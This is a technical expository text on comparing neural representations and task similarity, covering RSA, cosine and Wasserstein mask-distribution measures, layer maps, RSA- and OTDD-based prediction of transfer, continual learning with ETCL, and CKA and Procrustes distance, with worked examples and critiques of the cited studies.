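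RSA leaves open both the dissimilarity measure and the correlation used to compare the two dissimilarity matrices. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe 1 minus the Pearson correlation across units as a popular dissimilarity measure. It ignores the overall level of activation. Euclidean distance is another option. To compare the matrices, researchers often use the Spearman correlation because it needs only the ranks of the dissimilarities. Dissimilarities usually have no natural units, so a model can predict only their ratios or ranks (Diedrichsen et al., 2020).

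The two systems don't need matching units because the rows and columns of both matrices stand for items. A system with 24 units and a system with a million voxels both produce a 100-by-100 matrix for 100 pictures. Renumbering the units doesn't change the matrix either. For example, swapping the two units in a copy of the two-unit network gave a cosine similarity of only 0.22 between task B's vectors in the original and the copy, but the two networks have identical dissimilarity matrices, so RSA gives a correlation of 1. RSA does require matching items, which the researcher already has because both systems received the same ones.

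### The running example

The two-unit network is small enough to show the whole procedure. The table lists its values for all five measures. Tasks D and E have no activation vectors, and six pairs share a row because their values are identical.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance | Symmetrised KL | Wasserstein distance | MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.816 | 0.700 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
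| A–C | 0.993 | 0.141 | 0.879 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B–C | 0.743 | 0.806 | 0.879 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A–D, A–E, B–D, B–E, C–D, C–E | – | – | 0.879 | 0.4 | 0 |
| D–E | – | – | 1.758 | 0.8 | −1 |

Each column is the upper triangle of one dissimilarity matrix, except the columns for cosine similarity and MPC, whose values rise as tasks become more alike. This only reverses the sign of a rank correlation, so its absolute value is enough.

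For the three pairs that have activation vectors, cosine similarity ranks A–C first, A–B second and B–C last. Wasserstein distance ranks A–B first and ties the other two. The Spearman correlation between these rankings is exactly 0. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance give the same ranking, so their absolute correlation is 1. Across all ten pairs, symmetrised KL has a correlation of 0.71 with Wasserstein distance and an absolute correlation of 1 with MPC.

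Three pairs are far too few to draw general conclusions about the measures, but the example shows that cosine similarity and Wasserstein distance can be completely unrelated.

### The correlations in the trained network

Researchers usually use RSA to compare two systems, such as two brain regions or a brain and a model. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) also mentions comparing two stages of processing in the same brain or model. Nam and colleagues instead compare measures on the same layer of one network. Each matrix applies a different measure to the 630 pairs formed by their 36 tasks. A high correlation between two matrices therefore means that the two measures rank the pairs of tasks similarly on this network, not that two representations are similar.

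| Measures | Correlation with odds weighting | Comparisons reversed | Correlation with plain-accuracy weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance and cosine similarity | 0.89 | 14% | 0.66 |
| Symmetrised KL and Wasserstein distance | 0.73 | 23% | high |
| MPC and cosine similarity | 0.50 | 33% | 0.50 |

The correlations are absolute Spearman correlations. The third column uses the odds-weighted values to estimate how often two measures would disagree about which of two randomly chosen pairs of tasks is more alike. The estimate assumes that the two sets of distances follow a joint normal distribution after rescaling. Unrelated measures would disagree half the time, and even the measures with the highest correlation in the table would disagree in about one comparison in seven.

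The correlation between MPC and cosine similarity is the same under both weightings because neither measure uses a mask distribution. "High" in the last column is how Nam and colleagues describe the correlations among symmetrised KL, Wasserstein distance and MPC under plain-accuracy weighting. They also describe cosine similarity and Euclidean distance as highly correlated with each other.

Nam and colleagues attribute the 0.73 to symmetrised KL and Wasserstein distance both using the mask distributions. That is surely part of the reason, but Wasserstein distance agrees better with cosine similarity, which uses no ablation data. Sharing data apparently matters less here than how a measure weights the differences between tasks. Symmetrised KL gives extra weight to units whose keep-probabilities are close to 0 or 1, where the correction for infinite odds has the most influence, and this may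 be why it differs from the other two.

The plain-accuracy column helps show how much of MPC's low correlation with cosine similarity (0.50) comes from not weighting by the mask distribution. Replacing odds with plain accuracy lowers the correlation between Wasserstein distance and cosine similarity from 0.89 to 0.66, so the weighting matters. But 0.66 is still higher than MPC's 0.50, even though plain-accuracy weighting stays close to the raw accuracies that MPC uses. The remaining gap probably comes from other differences between the measures, such as the fact that MPC doesn't account for how many units separate two masks.

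Wasserstein distance behaves much like MPC under plain accuracy, but more like cosine similarity under odds weighting.

### How many observations are 630 pairs?

The 630 pairs are not independent, because each task belongs to 35 of them and one unusual task can shift all 35 distances. A few tasks that are far from all the others under both measures could raise the correlation considerably, even if the measures disagree about the remaining tasks.

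Neuroscientists have the same problem with pictures and sounds. For this reason, *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, a study of sighted and blind people, avoids standard significance tests. It shuffles the labels of the matrices 10,000 times and recomputes the correlation each time to show what correlations chance would produce. For Nam and colleagues' data, this would mean shuffling the 36 task labels in one matrix, moving each task's row and column together so that every task keeps its own set of distances.

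A correlation of 0.89 would almost certainly pass such a test, but the test only checks whether the measures are related at all. The precision of the 0.89 matters more. If the 630 pairs were independent, the usual formula would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.87 to 0.91. If they carried only as much information as 36 independent observations, one per task, the interval would be roughly 0.79 to 0.94. Under the same pessimistic assumption, the interval for the 0.73 is about 0.53 to 0.85, which overlaps the one for the 0.89. Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference, especially between correlations from the same tasks, but the order of the two is less certain than it would be with 630 independent pairs.

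Resampling would give a better estimate. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes a procedure that resamples both the subjects and the stimuli to estimate how much the results would vary with different ones. Here, the ten trained networks correspond to the subjects and the 36 tasks to the stimuli. Training more networks would not be enough on its own, because they would all learn the same tasks from the same data.

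### Why Wasserstein distance follows cosine similarity here

Nam and colleagues take the 0.89 as a sign that their framework preserves much of the structure that traditional measures capture. They do not explain why the distance between mask distributions follows the angle between activation vectors. The explanation below is an inference from their published numbers.

If units contribute independently, the Wasserstein distance between two tasks is the sum of the differences between their keep-probabilities. If a unit's keep-probability also rises with its activation, tasks with similar activations will have similar keep-probabilities and therefore a small Wasserstein distance.

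Changing the running example shows how much the second condition matters. Suppose tasks A, B and C have the same activations as before, but more active units now matter more, with a keep-probability of 0.5 + 0.4 × activation. The keep-probabilities become 0.86 and 0.82 for task A, 0.86 and 0.54 for task B, and 0.82 and 0.86 for task C. If the units are independent, the Wasserstein distances are 0.28 for A–B, 0.08 for A–C and 0.36 for B–C. Cosine similarity ranks the pairs in the same order, so the correlation between the two measures rises from 0 to 1.

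The trained network should resemble this second version, because a unit influences the next layer through its activation multiplied by its outgoing weights, which are the same for every task. Setting the unit to zero therefore removes nine times as much input from the next layer in a task where its activation is 0.9 as in a task where it is 0.1. Zeroing a unit whose activation is already near zero changes almost nothing, so its keep-probability must be close to 0.5. The null task probably adds to the resemblance, because it ties "no" answers to inactive units. Active units should therefore mostly raise accuracy on the other tasks, which puts their keep-probabilities above 0.5.

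The correlation of 0.661 between activation and importance fits this account, but it is an imperfect test because it pools all the units, whose outgoing weights differ. Wasserstein distance in the independent case compares each unit only with itself in another task, and the correlation within single units could be stronger or weaker than 0.661.

The correlation can rise from 0.661 for units to 0.89 for pairs of tasks if some pairs are further apart than others on many units at once. Without this pattern, adding up 24 noisy differences would not raise the correlation, because the signal and the noise grow together when every unit varies separately. The pattern seems likely here because tasks differ in how widely their reliance is spread, and a task's total importance has a correlation of 0.922 with its total activation.

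A sum of differences resembles a city-block distance between activation vectors more than an angle. The distinction probably matters little in this network, because cosine similarity and Euclidean distance rank the pairs in much the same way.

The same account may explain why plain-accuracy weighting lowers the agreement. Under plain accuracy, the keep-probabilities mostly reflect what a unit contributes to a heavily damaged network. Odds weighting gives more weight to masks under which the network still works. If those masks leave most of the active units on, the keep-probabilities will reflect a state closer to that of the intact network, whose activations cosine similarity compares.

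### How far near-independence goes

The explanation relies on the units being nearly independent, and the evidence for that is the average entropy drop of 4.62%. Whether this drop is small enough depends on how much it could change a Wasserstein distance.

A standard result called Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance between two distributions by √(KL/2), with KL in nats. Total variation is itself a transport cost, as *Transport Inequalities. A Survey* (2010) explains, so Pinsker's inequality turns a divergence into a limit on how much probability has to move. For a single unit, this is a limit on the Wasserstein distance in flips. The information theorist Katalin Marton extended it to many units. If Q is a mask distribution with n independent units and P is any other mask distribution, then

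W(P, Q) ≤ √(n × KL(P‖Q) / 2).

To apply this, let P be a task's actual mask distribution and let Q have the same keep-probabilities but independent units. KL(P‖Q) is then the difference between the summed entropies of the units and the entropy of the whole mask, which is the numerator of the entropy drop. For 24 units, a drop of 4.62% is at most 1.11 bits, or 0.77 nats. Marton's inequality gives

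W(P, Q) ≤ √(24 × 0.77 / 2) ≈ 3.0 flips.

An average task could therefore be up to three flips away from its independent version. When two such tasks are compared, their errors can add up, by the triangle inequality. The true distance between the two tasks is at least the sum of their keep-probability differences, but it could be up to six flips more.

A possible error of six flips is large compared with the differences between tasks, and it could easily reorder many pairs. Nam and colleagues' information figures give a rough limit on those differences. Knowing the state of one unit reduces uncertainty about the task by about 4.21%, which is 0.22 bits if all 36 tasks are equally likely beforehand. By Pinsker's inequality, applied to each unit, two tasks' keep-probabilities can then differ by at most 0.39 per unit on average, or about 9.5 flips over 24 units.

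Marton's limit of three flips is also not far above what can happen. For example, a mask distribution could keep each unit on with a probability of 0.665 half the time and 0.335 the other half. Each unit's overall keep-probability is then 0.5, but the units tend to be on or off together. This dependence is weak between any two units but adds up across all 24, putting the distribution 2.1 flips from its independent version. The entropy drop is 4.6%, almost exactly the published average.

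The real errors are probably smaller than this. They matter most when units depend on each other in different ways in the two tasks, as in tasks D and E. If interactions are similar across tasks, much of their effect should cancel. For example, two tasks with identical mask distributions have a Wasserstein distance of 0 and a keep-probability sum of 0, however strongly their units interact. Some indirect evidence also suggests that interactions add little. The entropy of the whole mask distribution, which accounts for interactions, predicted the order in which the network learned its tasks slightly less well than the summed entropies of single units, which ignore them (absolute correlations of 0.708 and 0.746).

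Near-independence thus makes the explanation plausible without proving it.

### Cosine similarity as a yardstick

Nam and colleagues chose odds weighting partly because it agreed with cosine similarity, so they can't also count that agreement as independent evidence that the weighted distribution is correct. The 0.89 accurately describes this network but is weak support for the method. The rejected weighting gave 0.66, so the choice of weighting raised the figure by 0.23.

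The link between entropy and learning order gives odds weighting some support that does not involve cosine similarity. But this link concerns how widely a task's reliance is spread, and a distribution could have the right spread for every task and still be wrong about which tasks are similar.

They defend cosine similarity as a reasonable point of comparison in a network this simple. The small entropy drop shows that the units hardly interact, so a measure that treats each unit separately should miss little. The argument has some force, because strong interactions would be a clear reason to distrust cosine similarity.

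But cosine similarity counts active, unused units even when there are no interactions. Tasks A, B and C have an entropy drop of zero, yet cosine similarity still pairs A with C rather than with B.

Suppose the task layer had 24 extra units, with random activations for each task and no connections to anything else. Ablating them would never affect accuracy, so symmetrised KL, Wasserstein distance and MPC between any two tasks would stay the same. Cosine similarity would change, because it includes their activations. With enough of these units, its ranking of the task pairs would be close to random, and its correlation with Wasserstein distance would fall towards zero. The first 24 alone would cut the entropy drop from 4.62% to 2.31% or less, because they add entropy but no dependence. By Nam and colleagues' standard, the network would look simpler, but cosine similarity would be a worse reference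 than before.

The 0.89 therefore depends on how many active but unused units training happened to leave in the network. Nam and colleagues found some, but evidently not enough to make the two rankings differ much.

The comparison with MPC also assumes a standard, in this case cosine similarity. Nam and colleagues say that MPC's lower correlation with cosine similarity shows that weighting preserves "representational fidelity", but elsewhere they criticize cosine similarity for ignoring causal relevance. A causal measure that differs from cosine similarity could be less accurate, or it could be detecting what cosine similarity misses, and the correlation alone can't distinguish these cases.

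They offer one piece of evidence from outside the measures, that cosine similarity and Wasserstein distance both match intuition. Both place "lexical expressions" near "synonyms", and "related actions" near "external features". The first pair is easy to accept, since both tasks concern words. The second is less obvious. The taxonomy behind the tasks classes actions as situational attributes and external features as attributes of the object itself, though it also puts synonyms and lexical expressions in different groups. Two hand-picked pairs are weak evidence, and since both measures agree on them, they give no reason to prefer either measure.

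RSA allows a more systematic version of this check. The taxonomy sorts the 36 tasks into six groups, which gives 145 pairs within a group and 485 between groups. A matrix with 0 for each within-group pair and 1 for each between-group pair could serve as a reference that depends on neither activations nor ablations. The measure that correlated more highly with this matrix would be closer to how psychologists classify the properties, though not necessarily to how the network performs the tasks.

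Two matrices can also correlate highly and still differ in structure. Brown and Farivar (2025), in *The topology of representational geometry*, sampled 1,000 points from the surface of a torus, a hollow doughnut, and flattened them into a ring. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.986, although a torus contains two independent loops and a ring only one. They regard this as a limit of RSA itself, because comparing distances one pair at a time can't reveal a shape that depends on all the points together. Cosine similarity and Wasserstein distance have a lower correlation, 0.89, so they could differ even more, and might for example sort the same tasks into different clusters.

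Task pairs on which the two measures disagree would therefore be the most useful to study. If two tasks have similar activations but a large Wasserstein distance, ablating the units that one needs should do little harm to the other. Masks that turn off only one or two units would make the fairest test, because they leave the network close to its normal state and probably had little influence on the mask distributions.

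## Using these measures to compare layers and to predict transfer between tasks

Nam and colleagues compared tasks within one layer of one network. The same measures can compare different layers, or networks trained separately on different tasks. If two tasks are similar in a useful way, a network trained on one should be a good starting point for learning the other. Researchers can test this with separate networks, but not with a single network.

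### Comparing two layers

RSA can compare two layers by correlating their dissimilarity matrices for the same inputs. Repeating this for every pair of layers (66 pairs for 12 layers) gives a similarity map with one row and one column per layer. If only the values near the diagonal are high, each layer rearranges the inputs a little. A square block of high values means several consecutive layers leave the arrangement nearly unchanged.

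Direct cosine similarity is normally meaningless between layers, because the units of one layer don't correspond to those of the next. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are an exception. Each of their layers computes an update and adds it to the activation vector it received:

new vector = old vector + update

A residual connection, also called a skip connection, adds a layer's output to its input. Entry 17 of the new vector is entry 17 of the old one plus whatever the layer added there, so all the layers use the same coordinates. Researchers can therefore compute the cosine between a single input's vectors at two depths.

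Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, tested whether this simple cosine measure agrees with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which, like RSA, compares how two layers arrange a set of inputs. They trained DeiT-S, a 12-layer image classifier with 384 units per layer, on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet image datasets. For each image, they took the vector that the network uses to choose a class, subtracted the average vector over all images, and computed the cosine between each layer's vector and the last layer's. On both datasets, the average cosine followed a similar trend to CKA across layers. The evidence is a pair of graphs without a correlation coefficient, so it supports a common trend but doesn't establish how closely the two measures agree.

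The agreement is informative because rotating one layer's activations changes cosine similarity but not CKA or RSA. If a layer turned every activation vector by 90 degrees, RSA would still give a correlation of 1, but the cosine between an input's vectors before and after the layer would be 0. This can happen in networks without skip connections. When Jiang and colleagues trained a plain nine-layer network on handwritten digits, CKA followed neither cosine nor the accuracy of the layers. In a version with skip connections, CKA followed accuracy.

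Skip connections limit how far a layer is likely to turn a vector, but small turns can add up. If each update is at right angles to the vector and a third as long, the cosine between neighboring layers is 0.949. Five such updates that turn the vector the same way rotate it by 92 degrees in total, so the cosine between the first and last vectors is about −0.04, while RSA still gives 1. The architecture alone therefore doesn't guarantee that cosine and CKA agree for distant layers. For them to agree, training has to keep the turns small or make them cancel out, as it seems to have done in DeiT-S.

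### What a layer map can show

The maps for the two datasets differed. On CIFAR-10, the early layers changed the vectors a lot, while the later layers were highly similar to one another. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes instead of 10, similarity fell quickly away from the diagonal throughout the network. The average cosine between layers was almost never negative on either dataset, although layers far apart were nearly at right angles.

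Jiang and colleagues explain the steady rise towards the last layer by assuming that training moves each input's vector along a straight line from the first layer to the last. The angle to the end point can only shrink along a straight line. They note that real networks follow this only approximately, so some inputs may break the pattern.

They also suggest that the plateau on CIFAR-10 marks redundant layers, which could be removed with little loss of accuracy. Cosine is weak evidence for this, because an update a third as long as the vector leaves the cosine at about 0.95 even if that update determines which class the network predicts. Removing the layers and measuring accuracy would show whether they are redundant.

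A more direct check, known as the logit lens, is to apply the network's final classifier to the vectors of earlier layers. In DeiT-S, accuracy measured this way rose along with cosine similarity to the last layer. Jiang and colleagues prove that a higher cosine similarity implies a higher predicted probability for the right class, but the proof assumes that both layers' vectors have the same length. In a real network, the length may change from layer to layer, and it affects the prediction but not the cosine similarity.

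They then trained networks to classify correctly from every layer, using one shared classifier. On CIFAR-10, a 12-layer network trained this way reached nearly its full training accuracy by about layer 7, while a normally trained one kept improving until layer 12. This training also made the early layers more similar to the last. Directly rewarding cosine similarity during training improved both similarity and accuracy much less. Because that reward hardly raised the cosine, the experiment doesn't show whether a higher cosine would improve accuracy by itself.

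This study has less evidence for language models. For one prompt given to two Llama 3 models, with 28 and 32 layers, the word that a model finally chose was often already the top candidate several layers earlier. In CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, similarity to the last layer rose with depth in both the text half and the image half. Timkey and van Schijndel's results also suggest a problem with comparing layers in language models. If a few units have very large activations, skip connections can carry those values from layer to layer and make the layers look alike. Subtracting the average vector removes the constant part of such activations but leaves their variation, so a layer map for a language model should come with a version that standardizes the units.

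### Predicting transfer with RSA

Transfer learning means starting from a network trained on one task (the source) and training it further on another (the target). It helps when the target has few labelled examples, but it requires choosing a source. In the 2018 project Taskonomy, Zamir and colleagues chose sources by testing them directly. They used 4 million indoor images to train a network for each of 26 visual tasks, such as estimating depth, finding edges and naming objects, then measured how well the networks transferred to other tasks.

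Dwivedi and Roig (2019), in *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning*, asked whether RSA could predict the results without further training. They ran the same 500 images through 20 of the Taskonomy networks, all with the same type of encoder (the part that turns an image into an internal representation). For each network, they built a matrix of the dissimilarity between every pair of images, measured as 1 minus the Pearson correlation between the encoder's outputs for the two images. They used the Spearman correlation between two networks' matrices as the similarity of their tasks.

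The tasks fell into three groups, concerned with flat image features (2D), the shape of the scene (3D) and meaning. The encoder's output showed these groups most clearly. In the first of its four blocks, nearly all the tasks had very similar representations, and the similarities shrank with depth. Applying RSA to the correct answers instead of the activations grouped the tasks mostly by the format of the answer. Two tasks can look alike at one depth and different at another, so choosing the depth after seeing the results would bias the comparison.

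Transfer measurements were available for 17 of the tasks. Across all pairs, their correlation with the RSA scores was 0.62 (Pearson) and 0.65 (Spearman). The average correlations were higher, at 0.70 and 0.76, when sources were compared separately for each target, which is all that choosing a source requires. The source with the highest RSA score was the best one for 7 of the 17 targets, among the top three for 14 and among the top five for 16. Picking one of the 16 candidates at random would achieve this for about one, three and five targets, respectively. RSA is therefore good for shortlisting sources, but a poor substitute for measuring transfer before making the final choice.

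The method also works with fewer images and smaller networks. Rankings from 400 or more images had a correlation above 0.99 with the ranking from 2,000 images. Rankings from small networks trained on images from a single building had an average correlation of 0.84 with those from the full networks. A researcher with a new task could therefore train a small, mediocre network on it, compare that network with the existing ones by RSA, and choose a promising existing network as the starting point for full training.

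Dwivedi and Roig tried this on Pascal VOC, an image dataset from a different domain. The task was semantic segmentation, which means labeling each pixel with the type of object it belongs to. The table lists some of the sources from highest to lowest RSA score. Accuracy is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over object types.

| Source task | Accuracy after transfer |
|---|---|
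| Object classification | 0.6492 |
| Scene classification | 0.6529 |
| Occlusion edges | 0.6496 |
| Semantic segmentation (indoor images) | 0.6487 |
| Reproducing the input image | 0.5901 |
| Finding vanishing points | 0.5891 |
| None (random starting weights) | 0.6083 |

The top four sources are within half a percentage point of one another, which is too close to rank them with any confidence. The paper nevertheless emphasizes that the network already trained for semantic segmentation was not the best source. The more useful result is that two sources did worse than random starting weights, and RSA had ranked both below the top four.

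### Later measures for trained networks

*Duality Diagram Similarity*, a 2020 follow-up, treats RSA as one of a family of measures. It reports correlations above 0.84 with transfer performance for every distance function tested, once the features are reweighted. On the Taskonomy networks, the best versions improved the correlation by 10% over earlier methods. The paper also uses the measure to choose which layer of a source network to transfer from.

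RSA compares how networks arrange images, while Song, Chen and colleagues, in *Deep Model Transferability from Attribution Maps*, compared which parts of an image each network responds to. An attribution map scores each pixel by its influence on the network's internal representation. They computed the maps for about 1,000 images, took the cosine between two networks' maps for each image, and used the reciprocal of the average cosine as the distance between the networks. One of the three attribution methods they tried multiplies each pixel by the slope of the output with respect to it, which approximates the effect of setting that pixel to zero. This method is the closest to ablation in any of these transfer studies, although it approximates removing parts of the input rather than parts of the network.

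Comparing 20 networks took about 20 GPU-hours and produced a pattern highly similar to Taskonomy's, while measuring transfer between them had taken thousands of GPU-hours. This gap grows with the number of tasks, because the comparison requires only one set of maps per network, while measuring transfer requires a training run for every ordered pair of tasks.

Transfer can work well from task A to task B and badly from B to A, but RSA scores and attribution distances are the same in both directions, so they can't express this difference. Song and colleagues and Dwivedi and Roig both argue that this does little harm, because choosing a source depends only on how the candidates rank for one target. They are partly right, since even a symmetric distance can make B the nearest task to A while C is the nearest to B. But a symmetric distance can't reproduce every set of rankings. Suppose B is a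 better source than C for target A, C is better than A for target B, and A is better than B for target C. The distance A–B would then have to be shorter than A–C, A–C shorter than B–C, and B–C shorter than A–B, which is a contradiction.

### Comparing datasets without trained networks

Another approach compares the tasks' data and needs no trained network. It treats a classification task as a set of labeled examples, and two tasks are similar if small changes turn one set into the other. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi built such a measure in 2020, the Optimal Transport Dataset Distance (OTDD). *Wasserstein Task Embedding for Measuring Task Similarities* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison faster.

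Wasserstein distance between datasets moves examples instead of masks, so the cost of a move is no longer a number of flips. Both methods use the 2-Wasserstein distance, which finds the plan with the lowest average squared distance between paired points and then takes the square root:

W₂(P, Q) = √(smallest possible average of ‖x − y‖²)

OTDD itself is the squared value.

Labels are harder to compare than images, because "coat" in one dataset has no obvious distance from "7" in another. OTDD represents each label by the set of images with that label and measures the Wasserstein distance between those sets. To reduce computation, it treats each set as a normal distribution, because a formula then gives the distance directly. If every image were a single number, the squared distance between two labels would be the squared difference of their means plus the squared difference of their standard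 deviations. With means of 2 and 5 and standard deviations of 1 and 3, the squared distance is 9 + 4 = 13.

Liu and colleagues then represent the labels as points whose ordinary distances approximate these label distances. For two sets of handwritten digits, ten coordinates per label were enough to keep the error below 7.3%. They append the coordinates of each image's label to the image's pixels, forming a single vector. The squared distance between two such vectors is the squared difference between the images plus, approximately, the squared distance between their labels. Each task is now a set of these vectors, and 2-Wasserstein distance can compare it with any other set of vectors of the same dimension.

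Liu and colleagues' method is faster because it solves one transport problem from a fixed cloud of reference points to each task, instead of one for every pair of tasks. Ten tasks need 10 transport problems instead of 45, and 36 tasks would need 36 instead of 630. For each task, the method records the average displacement of each reference point in a single vector. The Euclidean distance between two tasks' vectors only approximates their Wasserstein distance, because pairing the tasks' examples through the reference cloud is not always optimal. On five similar datasets, including handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, the fast version's distances had a correlation of 0.91 with OTDD distances.

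To test whether the distance predicts transfer, they trained a network on a source task, froze everything except its classifier, and trained a new classifier on the target task. They measured the benefit as the drop in error compared with a classifier trained the same way on a network with random weights. They also measured how much a network forgot its earlier tasks when it learned a new one. In every group of tasks, shorter distances went with more benefit and less forgetting.

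The 2025 journal version reports detailed figures for five image styles from the DomainNet collection. Liu and colleagues used each style in turn as the source and calculated the correlation between distance and poor transfer.

| Source style | Fast version | OTDD |
|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 0.774 | 0.783 |
| Sketches | 0.487 | 0.522 |
| Photographs | 0.518 | 0.523 |
| Quick drawings | 0.527 | 0.548 |
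| Paintings | 0.722 | 0.721 |

The fast version performs almost as well as OTDD, but it is less certain that either predicts transfer well. Each style has only four others to transfer to, and with four points a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. Since the paper reports all these values as significant, the calculation must treat repeated training runs as separate observations. Repeated runs reduce the noise in the measured transfer without adding new pairs of tasks.

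The distance between two tasks is the same for every network, although some networks may transfer between them better than others. It also depends on raw pixels, so swapping black and white in every image could produce a dataset far from the original, even though a network trained on the original images might still find useful edges in the new ones.

### Finding similar tasks during continual learning

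In continual learning, a network learns one task after another, usually without access to the old data. It risks overwriting what it learned before, but it could also reuse that knowledge if it had a way to identify which earlier tasks are relevant. *Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses Wasserstein distance to identify them in a method called ETCL.

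ETCL gives each task a mask with one entry per weight, not per unit. The mask selects part of the network for the task, and the selected weights are then frozen, so later tasks can use them but not change them. Before learning a new task, ETCL looks for similar earlier ones:

1. It runs 5% of the new task's training data through the current network and through an untrained network of the same design.
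2. In each network, it finds the main directions along which the activations vary.
3. It computes the Wasserstein distance between these directions and the stored directions of every earlier task, then divides by the total over all earlier tasks.
4. It counts an earlier task as similar if its share of the total is smaller in the trained network than in the untrained one by at least a set threshold.

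If ETCL finds similar tasks, it uses the closest one to guide the start of training. It also adjusts the classifier weights of the similar tasks so that those tasks can benefit from the new one.

Comparing tasks in an untrained network shows how similar the data look before any learning, and repeating the comparison in a trained network shows whether earlier learning has brought the tasks closer. This differs from comparing datasets alone or comparing separately trained networks. Wang and colleagues prefer Wasserstein to Euclidean distance because it accounts for the shape of a distribution, and Nam and colleagues give much the same reason for using masks.

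ETCL was tested on sequences of similar tasks and on mixed sequences. In F-EMNIST, each task uses one person's handwriting, and in F-CelebA, each task is to tell whether a particular celebrity is smiling. The table gives average accuracy in percent after the last task.

| Sequence | Separate network per task | ETCL with Euclidean distance | Full ETCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-EMNIST, 10 tasks | 69.85 | 74.22 | 80.32 |
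| F-EMNIST, 35 tasks | 71.55 | 72.71 | 82.57 |
| F-CelebA, 10 tasks | 75.55 | 83.10 | 87.27 |
| F-CelebA, 20 tasks | 76.09 | 78.89 | 86.82 |
| Mixed handwriting, 20 tasks | 77.44 | 77.07 | 78.81 |
| Mixed photographs, 20 tasks | 64.50 | 66.10 | 68.31 |

Full ETCL averaged 84.25% on the four sequences of similar tasks, compared with 78.94% for the best of seven other methods. On five sequences of dissimilar tasks, it showed no forgetting and averaged 80.89%, slightly above the 80.06% for separate networks.

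Using Euclidean distance reduced performance by an average of 7.0 percentage points on the similar sequences but only 2.0 on the mixed ones. This is a little surprising, because telling similar tasks from dissimilar ones should matter most when a sequence contains both. On the similar sequences, a detector that always output "similar" would be right. The comparison may also have changed more than the distance, since Wang and colleagues describe it as removing their similarity metric and using Euclidean distance instead. It is therefore better evidence for the detector as a whole than for Wasserstein distance in particular.

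The rule in step 4 is also hard to reconcile with the published thresholds, which range from 0.5 to 0.95. The shares add up to 1, so a task's share can fall by 0.5 only if it was at least half the total distance. With 34 earlier tasks at similar distances, each share is about 0.03, which is too small to fall that far. The second task in a sequence could never count as similar to the first, because the share of a single earlier task is always 1 and cannot fall. Since changing the metric had a large effect on accuracy, the experiments probably used a somewhat different rule from the printed one.

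Wang and colleagues also prove that any classifier's error on a new task is at most its error on the old task, plus a term for how much the inputs differ, plus a term for how often the two tasks label the same input differently. They conclude that transfer avoids harm only if both extra terms are zero. The bound doesn't show this, because the error can be low even when the bound is high. The proof measures the difference between inputs by comparing probabilities point by point, as total variation does, so it gives no particular reason to use Wasserstein distance between activations.

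### Where the meanings of "similar task" come apart

Two tasks are similar under RSA if networks trained on them arrange the same inputs in similar ways, and similar under OTDD if their examples and classes lie close together in input space. Someone choosing a source network needs to know whether training on one task helps with the other.

The Taskonomy tasks all use the same images, so a distance based on images alone would be zero for every pair of tasks, and most of the tasks have no classes for OTDD to compare. RSA still separates them into groups that partly predict transfer. On Pascal VOC, where the task was the same but the images differed, pretraining on that task with indoor scenes gave no advantage over pretraining on object classification.

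How useful a source task is also depends on the transfer procedure. Dwivedi and Roig trained the whole network further, which can correct a poor starting point, while Liu and colleagues trained only a new classifier. A source could do well under one procedure and badly under the other, even though its RSA score and dataset distance would be the same in both.

The sharpest conflict arises when two tasks differ only in how they name their answers. Suppose one task labels smiling faces 1 and other faces 0, and a second reverses the labels on the same photographs. OTDD is zero because it represents each label by its images, and the two sets of images match. Two networks could also arrange the photographs identically, giving an RSA correlation of 1. Transfer should be nearly perfect if each task has its own classifier. But if the tasks share a classifier and the network has no input indicating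 which task applies, learning the second task destroys performance on the first, and the labelling term in Wang and colleagues' bound reaches its maximum.

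## Wasserstein and cosine geometry for whole representations

Cosine similarity compares two activation vectors, and the Wasserstein distance of Nam and colleagues compares two mask distributions. For whole layers, the counterpart of cosine similarity is CKA, which Jiang and colleagues used to map the layers of an image classifier. The counterpart of Wasserstein distance is Procrustes distance, although it is usually defined in terms of rotating one layer's activations onto another's rather than moving probability.

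### The centred kernel matrix and CKA

Centring a layer's input-by-unit table of activations means subtracting each unit's average over the M inputs. From here on, X and Y stand for centred tables from two layers. The centred kernel matrix of X is

K_X = XXᵀ

The matrix's entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the centred activation vectors for inputs i and j. The matrix is M × M regardless of the number of units in the layer, and rotating or renumbering the units doesn't change it.

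For the two-unit network, with tasks A, B and C as the inputs, the kernel matrix is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.041 | −0.099 | 0.058 |
| B | −0.099 | 0.251 | −0.152 |
| C | 0.058 | −0.152 | 0.094 |

These numbers also determine the Euclidean distances, because the squared distance between inputs i and j is K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij. For A and B this gives 0.490, the square of the 0.700 found earlier. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) misprints the last term as −K_ij², which would give 0.282. The error doesn't affect the paper's theorem.

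CKA treats each kernel matrix as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine between the two lists:

CKA = Σ K_X(i, j) K_Y(i, j) / (‖K_X‖ ‖K_Y‖)

The sum runs over all pairs of inputs, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1. As with ordinary cosine, 1 − CKA is not a metric, but *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) points out that the angle, arccos(CKA), is one.

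### Procrustes distance and the meaning of "shape"

Procrustes distance keeps the activation tables and looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings them closest together:

P(X, Y) = the smallest possible ‖X − YQ‖

If one layer has fewer units, adding columns of zeros to its table makes the two tables the same width. The Procrustes distance between the two-unit network and its copy with the units swapped is 0, because Q can be the matrix that swaps the columns back.

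Statisticians call this a shape distance, where a shape is the arrangement of a set of points, ignoring position, rotation and overall size. Here each input is a point, and reflections are ignored too, because renumbering the units can amount to a reflection. Nam and colleagues use "shape-sensitive" in a largely unrelated sense, which concerns how probability is arranged over masks.

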